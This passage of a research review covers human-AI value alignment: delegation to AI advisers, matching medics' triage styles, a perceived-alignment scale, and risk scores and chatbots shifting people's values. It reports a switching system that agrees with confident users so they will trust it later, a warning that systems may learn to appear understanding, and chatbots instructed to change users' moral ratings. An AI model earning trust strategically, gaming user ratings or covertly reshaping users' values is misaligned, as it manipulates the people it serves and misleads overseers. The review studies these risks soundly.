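Across the new tasks combined, preferences moved 12.9 points towards the fully aligned adviser, a significant change. Park and colleagues suggest that people who hand over a task pay more attention to the decisions an adviser would make. When people only ask for advice, they can still reject it, so an unexpected answer does them little harm.

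The table gives limited support to that explanation. None of the leads in the new tasks was significant on its own, and the smallest was for letting an adviser act, where the decision should matter most. The shift could also have come from other differences between the two parts. Participants could read all the replies before choosing in the dilemmas, but in the new tasks they had to guess from memory or a short recap what each adviser would do.

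In principle, reasons should be more useful for that guess than past decisions. The delivery robot's daily choice of route B, for example, gave its owner no warning about route A. An adviser that rejects the unethical job to protect the person's reputation might accept an unethical job that nobody would hear about. However, experiments on written reasoning have found that a chatbot's stated reasons may not drive its recommendations. People were therefore partly justified in looking at what the advisers recommended.

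The rise in refusals is the clearest result, because participants answered the consulting and acting questions about the same six tasks. People often refused to let an adviser act even when it matched both their decisions and their reasons. The third of participants with the strongest value preferences refused drafting help 41% of the time, compared with 16% for the third with the weakest. This group was also more reluctant to consult an adviser, but not reliably more likely to refuse to let one act, perhaps because so many participants refused that anyway.

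*People are wary of AI giving moral advice* offers a possible reason. Across four studies with 2,604 people, even those who agreed with an AI adviser's moral decision expected to disagree with it more in future than they would with a human adviser. Someone with that expectation could refuse to give the AI the next task even if they liked all its answers so far.

All the delegation in Park and colleagues' study was hypothetical. No adviser sent an apology or rejected a candidate, so participants' choices had no consequences for them. With real tasks, they might delegate less for fear of an embarrassing message, or more because they were busy. Participants also could not watch an adviser succeed or fail at one task before trusting it with another. Since the researchers did not score any results, we cannot tell from the study whether the people who refused were wise to do so or missed out on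 useful help.

Delegation can also be partial. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) analyses a treatment decision in which someone chooses which facts about patients to reveal to an AI whose alignment is unknown. More information makes the AI more useful if it is aligned and more harmful if it is not. The paper's solution is to reveal only the attributes that identify rare groups with a high need for treatment, so that the AI cannot tell the remaining patients apart. A clinician who was unsure of a model's objective could use this approach to limit the model's influence while still using it.

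### Matching one expert when experts disagree

In battlefield triage, two experienced medics can agree about every injury and still treat the patients in a different order. Researchers in decision-maker alignment therefore measure how one person makes such trade-offs and build a system that makes them the same way. DARPA, the US defence research agency, is investigating through its In the Moment programme whether this makes people more willing to delegate decisions to the system.

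Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, focused on two attributes. One is the priority a medic gives to saving as many lives as possible. A medic who scores high on it may treat several moderately injured patients before one severely wounded patient. The other is the priority the medic gives to patients likely to function well after treatment.

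The researchers measured these attributes with short scenarios. In one, the medic sees two casualties and picks one of five courses of action. A smoothing method turns the medic's answers across several scenarios into a probability distribution, which keeps the information that a person usually favours saving the most lives but sometimes does not. The researchers did the same for each AI system and compared the distributions with the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

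JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M).

P and Q are the two distributions, M is their average, and KL measures how much one distribution differs from another. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. As a simplified example, suppose a medic chooses the option that saves the most lives 80% of the time. A system that does so 60% of the time has a divergence of 0.03 from the medic, and one that does so 20% of the time has a divergence of 0.28.

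A medic and a system can have a low divergence and still disagree about a patient. If the medic saves the larger group in one half of the cases and the system does so in the other half, their distributions are identical but they disagree every time. The measure captures a general style of decision, which may be too coarse for someone about to hand over a specific decision.

Participants saw unexplained decisions by anonymous decision-makers, without knowing whether each was a person or an AI. They then rated how much they trusted each decision-maker and how willing they were to delegate to it. In the first full trial, with 32 military medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. Cohn and colleagues attributed this partly to having only about 12 scenarios per attribute. Their preliminary analyses had suggested that an accurate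 profile needed 30 to 50.

For the next study, the researchers added a score for the severity of each patient's injuries, showed participants the options that the decision-maker had rejected, and changed how they built the distributions. Alignment on saving the most lives now predicted trust and willingness to delegate, but alignment on patients' later quality of life did not do so consistently. The researchers then developed a new way to score the attributes, based on how a larger group had answered the same scenarios. When they reanalyzed the data with it, alignment on either attribute predicted trust and delegation.

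The improvement is promising, but it needs a test on new participants because the researchers developed the new scoring after the old one gave a weak result. The study also used only six scenarios for each delegation decision, fewer than in the trial they considered too small. Willingness to delegate does not make the delegation wise, since two medics who share a bias may each be happy to delegate to a system that copies the other.

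Cohn and colleagues recognise this danger, warning that a system matched to somebody who cares strongly about quality of life could give lower priority to patients with severe disabilities. They recommend that personalised systems complement medical standards instead of overriding them. *ALIGN* (2025) describes a scenario in which a thief has more serious injuries than the person who tried to stop the theft. A language model without instructions about values treated the thief first. When the researchers asked it to give weight to what people morally deserve, it treated the other person first because of their "moral merit". A medic who held that view might find the model with this instruction more trustworthy, but the thief would have good reason to object.

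### Two ways to match an attribute

*Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues, 2025) compared two methods of matching a system to a person's tolerance for risk. The systems chose among four insurance options for three invented customers: Alex, who avoids all risk (a tolerance of 0); Brie, in the middle (0.5); and Chad, who is highly tolerant of risk (1).

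The classical method stores 5,000 past cases. For a new choice, it finds the cases most similar to each option, estimates the risk tolerance that each option implies, and picks the option whose risk tolerance is closest to the customer's own. The other method gives a language model a written description of the customer and collects five answers as votes. It then collects five more using the descriptions of the other two customers, subtracts those votes from the first set, and picks the option with the highest total.

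On 1,000 test questions for each customer, the classical method chose the correct option 89.2% of the time, compared with 89.5% for the language-model method using GPT-5 and 89.2% using GPT-4. Although the averages were similar, the language models were almost perfect for Alex and Chad but less accurate for Brie, while the classical method's accuracy varied less across the three. Mainali and colleagues note that moderate risk tolerance is hard to describe in words without borrowing from descriptions of the extremes.

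The answer key may also have contributed. The original data labelled risk tolerance only as high or low, and the researchers trained a neural network to estimate the levels in between, so Brie's correct answers came from its estimates. The experiment shows that both methods can imitate a specified level of risk tolerance. No real customers took part, so it doesn't show whether anyone would trust the result or choose better insurance with it.

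### Asking people how aligned a model seems

Researchers measuring perceived alignment mostly had to write their own questions, which makes their results hard to compare. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, developed a common questionnaire. They started with 1,429 statements from earlier studies, removed duplicates and irrelevant ones, and had seven experts rate the remaining 274. They kept 13 statements after testing the best 106 on 607 people and checking the result on another 259.

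Eight of the statements concern value understanding, such as whether the system "can put itself in my shoes". The other five concern value manifestation, which is whether the system's actions reflect what the user wants. These five are all worded negatively, such as "led me away from what I wanted", so researchers reverse the answers before scoring. The overall score is the average of the two components.

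To test the scale, Hegemann and colleagues showed people a self-driving car that turned left either carefully or riskily, and a travel assistant meant to plan a budget trip to London. One version of the assistant planned for London, England, while the other planned for London, Ontario, and ignored the budget. The better versions scored much higher on value manifestation, by 0.81 standard deviations for the car and 0.96 for the assistant. The differences in value understanding were smaller, at 0.24 and 0.45. Both components correlated with trust (0.64 and 0.60), as the researchers expected, but not so closely that the scale was measuring only trust.

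The two components can help a designer identify what users are unhappy with. If people feel understood but dislike what the system does, better explanations are unlikely to be enough. Hegemann and colleagues expect that explanations could raise the understanding score without improving the system's actions.

The scale cannot measure what the model is optimising. An assistant that plans a trip to the wrong London may have the right objective and have misread one word, but its users will still report that it led them away from what they wanted. Users may also rate a model highly when its objective differs from theirs. The delivery robot's owner would probably have done so while route B was open, and so might a traveller who never learned that an airline had sponsored the booking assistant's recommendation.

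Hegemann and colleagues suggest that developers could eventually use the scores to train AI systems, but warn that a system trained this way "may learn to appear understanding rather than to understand". They recommend combining the scale with measures of behaviour that do not depend on the user's impression.

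## Is a model that shares the person's objectives always the better teammate?

People may trust a model more when it seems to share their values, without making better decisions with it. If it ranks the options exactly as they do, it can leave their usual mistakes uncorrected. But they may stop listening to a model that disagrees with them often enough to be useful. Their values may also change while they use it.

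### When a different ranking helps

*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) studies an algorithm that ranks a set of options and shows its top few to a person, as a navigation app does when it suggests routes. The person then picks whichever of those looks best. The person has a true ranking of the options but perceives it with some error, like someone choosing a flat after one short viewing. The algorithm counts as misaligned if its own true ranking differs from the person's true ranking.

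In the simplest example, Alice chooses among three routes, and only the best one has any value to her. On her own, she picks it 90% of the time and mistakes the second-best route for it the other 10%. She never mistakes the worst route for the best. If an algorithm shares her ranking and shows her its top two routes, she sees the two she confuses and still chooses correctly 90% of the time. If the algorithm wrongly ranks the worst route second, she sees the best and the worst, and she chooses correctly every time.

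The same thing can happen when every option has some value. Suppose four flats are worth 100, 2, 1 and 1 to a tenant (values from another of Song and colleagues' examples), and the algorithm always shows its top two. The tenant's errors follow the Mallows model, in which the probability of perceiving a particular ranking is proportional to

exp(−φd).

Here d is the number of pairs the ranking puts in the wrong order, and φ measures the tenant's accuracy. The table shows the results when φ is 1.

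| Flats the tenant sees | Chance of choosing the best flat | Average value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| All four, with no algorithm | 64% | 65.0 |
| Best and second-best (aligned algorithm) | 73% | 73.6 |
| Best and third-best (misaligned algorithm) | 84% | 84.6 |
| Second-best and third-best (misaligned algorithm) | 0% | 1.7 |

The aligned algorithm helps the tenant, but the algorithm that swaps the second and third flats helps more because it removes the wrong choice the tenant is most likely to make.

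This advantage depends on the second-best flat being worth much less than the best. If it were worth more than about 43, the aligned list would be better, since confusing two good flats would matter little. The tenant also has to be reasonably good at telling the flats apart. Someone who chose at random would get an average of 51 from the aligned list and 50.5 from the misaligned one. The best flat must also stay on the list, as the last row shows. Song and colleagues prove more generally that swapping two of the options a person values least always helps, while moving the person's favourite down the algorithm's ranking always hurts.

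The helpful algorithm therefore has to identify the tenant's favourite and be wrong about the other flats in a way that happens to help. An algorithm designed to help the tenant find the best possible flat, and to account for the tenant's errors, would choose the "misaligned" list on purpose. The example is a good argument against copying a person's ranking, but it gives no reason to avoid sharing the person's objective.

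A single algorithm may also have to serve people with different tastes. Song and colleagues took about 5,000 people's sushi rankings, added simulated errors, and looked for the best menu of three out of five kinds. Once the simulated diners were accurate enough, every menu helped a smaller share of them, because a diner who can reliably find a favourite is worse off if the menu omits it. At most levels of accuracy, the menu with the highest total satisfaction left more people worse off than the alternatives did. Some randomness can help in such cases, because if a minority's favourite occasionally appears, the people who want it gain a lot and most others ignore it.

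No real diners chose from these menus. Song and colleagues also assume in their model that the order of a list does not influence people, which they acknowledge is almost certainly false.

### Agreement where people feel sure

Even excellent advice is useless if people ignore it. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, start from earlier evidence that people judge a model largely by whether it agrees with them when they feel confident. They turn this into a rule for when a person follows advice:

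- If the person's confidence in their own judgement is above a threshold, they keep that judgement.
- If it is below the threshold, they follow the model with probability 1 − D, where D is the share of their confident cases in which the model disagrees with them.

The team's total loss is then

L = H_sure + M_unsure + (H_unsure − M_unsure) × D.

H_sure and H_unsure are the person's errors in the cases where they feel sure and unsure, and M_unsure is the model's errors in the cases where the person feels unsure.

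Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clinician sees 100 patients. The clinician feels sure about 60 and is wrong about 6 of them, and feels unsure about 40 and would be wrong about 16 of them without help. The clinician consults a model only about the 40 difficult patients, and ignores its advice on them as often as it disagrees with the clinician about the other 60. One model makes only 4 errors on the difficult patients, so following it every time would prevent 12 errors. But it disagrees with the clinician about half of the other patients, so half of that benefit is lost and the team makes 6 + 4 + 12 × 0.5 = 16 errors. A second model makes 8 errors on the difficult patients but disagrees about only a tenth of the others, and the team makes 6 + 8 + 8 × 0.1 = 14.8 errors. The team does better with the second model, even though it is less accurate on the difficult patients, because the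 clinician follows its advice more often.

Under the rule, a model that correctly contradicted the clinician about all 6 confident mistakes would fix none of them, and the clinician would follow its other advice less often. This is pessimistic, since real clinicians might reconsider. Trust also does not always depend on agreement. The participants in Park and colleagues' study preferred an adviser that used their values to argue for the opposite decision.

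Amin and colleagues prove that a single model faces a trade-off between agreeing with people where they feel sure and being right where they feel unsure. If a model is adjusted in small steps to agree with people more, and each step also moves it away from the right answers where people are unsure, the accuracy it loses there for each unit of agreement grows without limit as it approaches the best possible imitator. The loss is steeper when people's confident judgements are less accurate.

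In their simulated college admissions, for example, test scores are the better guide to one group of applicants, the one the admissions committee feels confident about, and school grades are the better guide to the other. A model with one set of weights for everybody has to compromise between the two. But the proof covers a simple type of classifier, and a model that could tell the groups apart would not need to compromise.

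Amin and colleagues train two models. One learns to imitate people in cases where they feel sure, and the other learns to give correct answers in cases where they feel unsure. For each new case, the system shows the advice of whichever model is more confident, so it does not need a measure of how sure the person feels.

They tested this on photographs of five everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and five breeds of dog, which people often confuse. In a pilot study, people gave 4,644 labels for 500 images. The researchers used these labels to simulate people's answers and confidence on other images, then applied the rule above to simulate whether people would follow the advice. The simulated people were right 65.1% of the time without advice.

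| Model | Accuracy of the model alone | Accuracy of the team |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Imitates people where they feel sure | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Aims to be right where people feel unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained for team performance | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Switches between the two specialists | 82.6% | 75.1% |

Switching improved the team's accuracy by 6.0 percentage points over the standard model and 4.2 points over the single model trained for team performance. Amin and colleagues report these gains as up to 9% and 6%, which are percentages of the lower score in each comparison. The imitator made the team less accurate than people working alone, so agreement alone was harmful.

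However, the switching system was much more accurate without its simulated partner, so it would have been best to let it label the pictures alone. It was also far more accurate than the standard model, whose training the researchers had stopped early to leave people something to contribute. Some of the team's gain may have come from better advice rather than greater trust. The reliance rule was part of the simulation, so the results cannot show whether real people would follow it.

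"Alignment" in this work means agreement in judgement. The simulated people and all the models had the same objective, which was to name the picture correctly, so the experiment does not show that sharing an objective can hurt a team. But the switching system earns trust in an uncomfortable way. It tends to agree with people when they feel sure so that they will listen at other times. Someone who discovered this might reasonably give its agreement less weight, and the reliance rule does not account for that.

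### When a score changes how people weigh risk

A judge deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial has to weigh the risk of a new offence against the defendant's liberty. Supporters of risk scores usually assume that a score improves the judge's estimate of the risk without changing how the judge weighs it against liberty. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) tested this assumption with 2,140 members of the public. About half considered defendants awaiting trial, and the others considered applications for government home-improvement loans.

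Some participants saw a computer's estimate of the risk and some did not. In each group, about three quarters made decisions and a quarter estimated the risk themselves. Green and Chen did not ask anyone to do both, because a question about risk would have made people think about it more. They used participants' average risk estimate for each defendant or applicant as a stand-in for what the people making decisions believed. They could then compare decisions at the same perceived risk, with and without the computer's estimate.

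For a loan applicant with a perceived 30% risk of default, the chance of rejection was 8.7% without the score and 18.8% with it. In the detention cases, the score made people more sensitive to differences in risk. It lowered the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points at a perceived risk of 30% and raised it by 8.7 points at 60%.

These changes cancelled out much of the benefit of better predictions. The loan score made people's estimates more accurate and reduced average perceived risk from 38.5% to 24.3%. In Green and Chen's simulations, this would have cut the rejection rate to 14.9% if people had weighed risk as before, but the change in how they weighed it raised the rate to 23.2%. For defendants, the change in how people weighed risk reduced detention overall but widened the gap between Black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

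Participants who had seen a score based their decisions more on risk than those who had not, but they did not seem to notice. They expressed less support than the others for basing decisions on risk. The score also made no difference to how participants said officials should prioritise risk and other concerns.

Green and Chen's method may have made the decision-makers look more cautious than they were. Only the people who estimated risk earned a bonus for accuracy, so those who made decisions may have paid less attention to the score and believed the risk was higher than Green and Chen assumed. This could explain part of the loan result, since the actual rejection rate barely changed (22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it).

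Professionals may also react differently from the public. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones.

A recommendation can also change decisions by making it costly to disagree. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, add this cost to the threshold rule from the pneumonia case. Suppose the model recommends no treatment, and a clinician who overrules it and turns out to be wrong faces an audit. If the clinician dreads the audit as much as three extra false alarms, the loss from a false alarm rises from 1 to 4 and the threshold becomes

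4 / (4 + 9) ≈ 0.31.

The clinician would now not treat the patient whose probability of pneumonia is 0.3, even though the clinician still believes that a missed case is nine times as bad for the patient as a false alarm.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that a model should sometimes give no recommendation when it is least certain. This withholds information but lets people use their own threshold. They also suggest that if people are afraid to overrule a particular recommendation, the model should make it less often.

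The clinician's fear of an audit can also mislead developers. If they inferred the clinician's values from decisions made with the model, a threshold of 0.31 would suggest that the clinician considers a miss only 2.25 times as bad as a false alarm. They might then raise the model's cut-off to 0.31 and conclude that the model was aligned.

### Can a conversation change what people value?

Risk scores emphasise one consideration by design, but a chatbot may shift people's priorities even when its developers have told it to stay neutral. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice about three dilemmas, such as whether somebody should take a better job in a city where their partner does not want to live. After each dilemma, participants completed part of a standard values questionnaire. Before writing about the second, 150 of them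 discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been prompted to help them think without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

Compared with people who had read the summary, those who had chatted shifted towards personal interests by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. The effect was small to medium and came mainly from people valuing personal success and status more. It was similar for all three models and had almost disappeared by the next dilemma. How much people liked the chatbot did not predict how far they shifted.

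The chats took a few minutes longer than the reading, so extra time to think may have caused some of the change. Rahman and colleagues did not score which option people recommended, so it is unclear whether the shift changed anyone's advice. Participants moved in the same direction from different starting points, but they did not become noticeably more alike in their values or their advice.

The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer. In Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 people rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, then to 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, then to 4.7 after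 two weeks. Ratings did not change for acts discussed with a neutral chatbot, and people found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

The persuasive chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues report checks that ruled out this explanation, but a larger study in which the chatbot also argued towards the extremes would be more convincing.

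A model that shares a person's values could have more power to change what they want, because appeals to values people already hold may be especially persuasive. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people discussed American defence spending with a chatbot that presented the same facts in either a pacifist or a fiscally conservative framing. People's preferences moved in the intended direction if the framing matched their values, and in the opposite direction if it did not.

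### Does it count as alignment if the person moved?

Suppose a loan officer cares more about helping poor applicants than about avoiding defaults, but the model weights defaults heavily. After a year of working with the model, the officer makes the same decisions the model would. Their objectives now seem to match, although nobody has changed the model.

The officer's original values shouldn't be the only ones that count, because people learn from good advice. A clinician who sees what happened to patients with missed pneumonia, for example, may have good reason to take misses more seriously. Another possibility, suggested by Song and colleagues' model, is that people know their own preferences imperfectly and a change may bring them closer to what they wanted all along. But if only the officer's current values count, a model could become aligned with anyone just by persuading them to adopt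 its objectives.

A better test is whether the person would still endorse the change after learning what caused it and spending time away from the model. The clinician who fears an audit would not, because their view of the harm to patients never changed. Green and Chen's participants probably wouldn't either, since they said they wanted risk to matter less while giving it more weight. In Rahman and colleagues' study, a decision made right after the chat could have reflected priorities that the person did not have an hour earlier or later. The changes Teng and colleagues found lasted longer, but that alone does not make them the person's considered view.

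Green and Chen argue that a change in how public officials weigh risk is a change in public policy, and that a risk score can cause it without any democratic debate. Even if a judge sincerely endorses the priorities built into a score, adopting them could mean departing from the balance the law requires.

Developers can at least avoid mistaking the model's influence for the person's values. Rahman and colleagues recommend measuring values before an interaction and independently of the model, or again after a delay. If developers did both in the pneumonia clinic and found that the clinicians' answers had moved towards the model's cut-off, they could show the clinicians both sets of answers and ask which they stood by.
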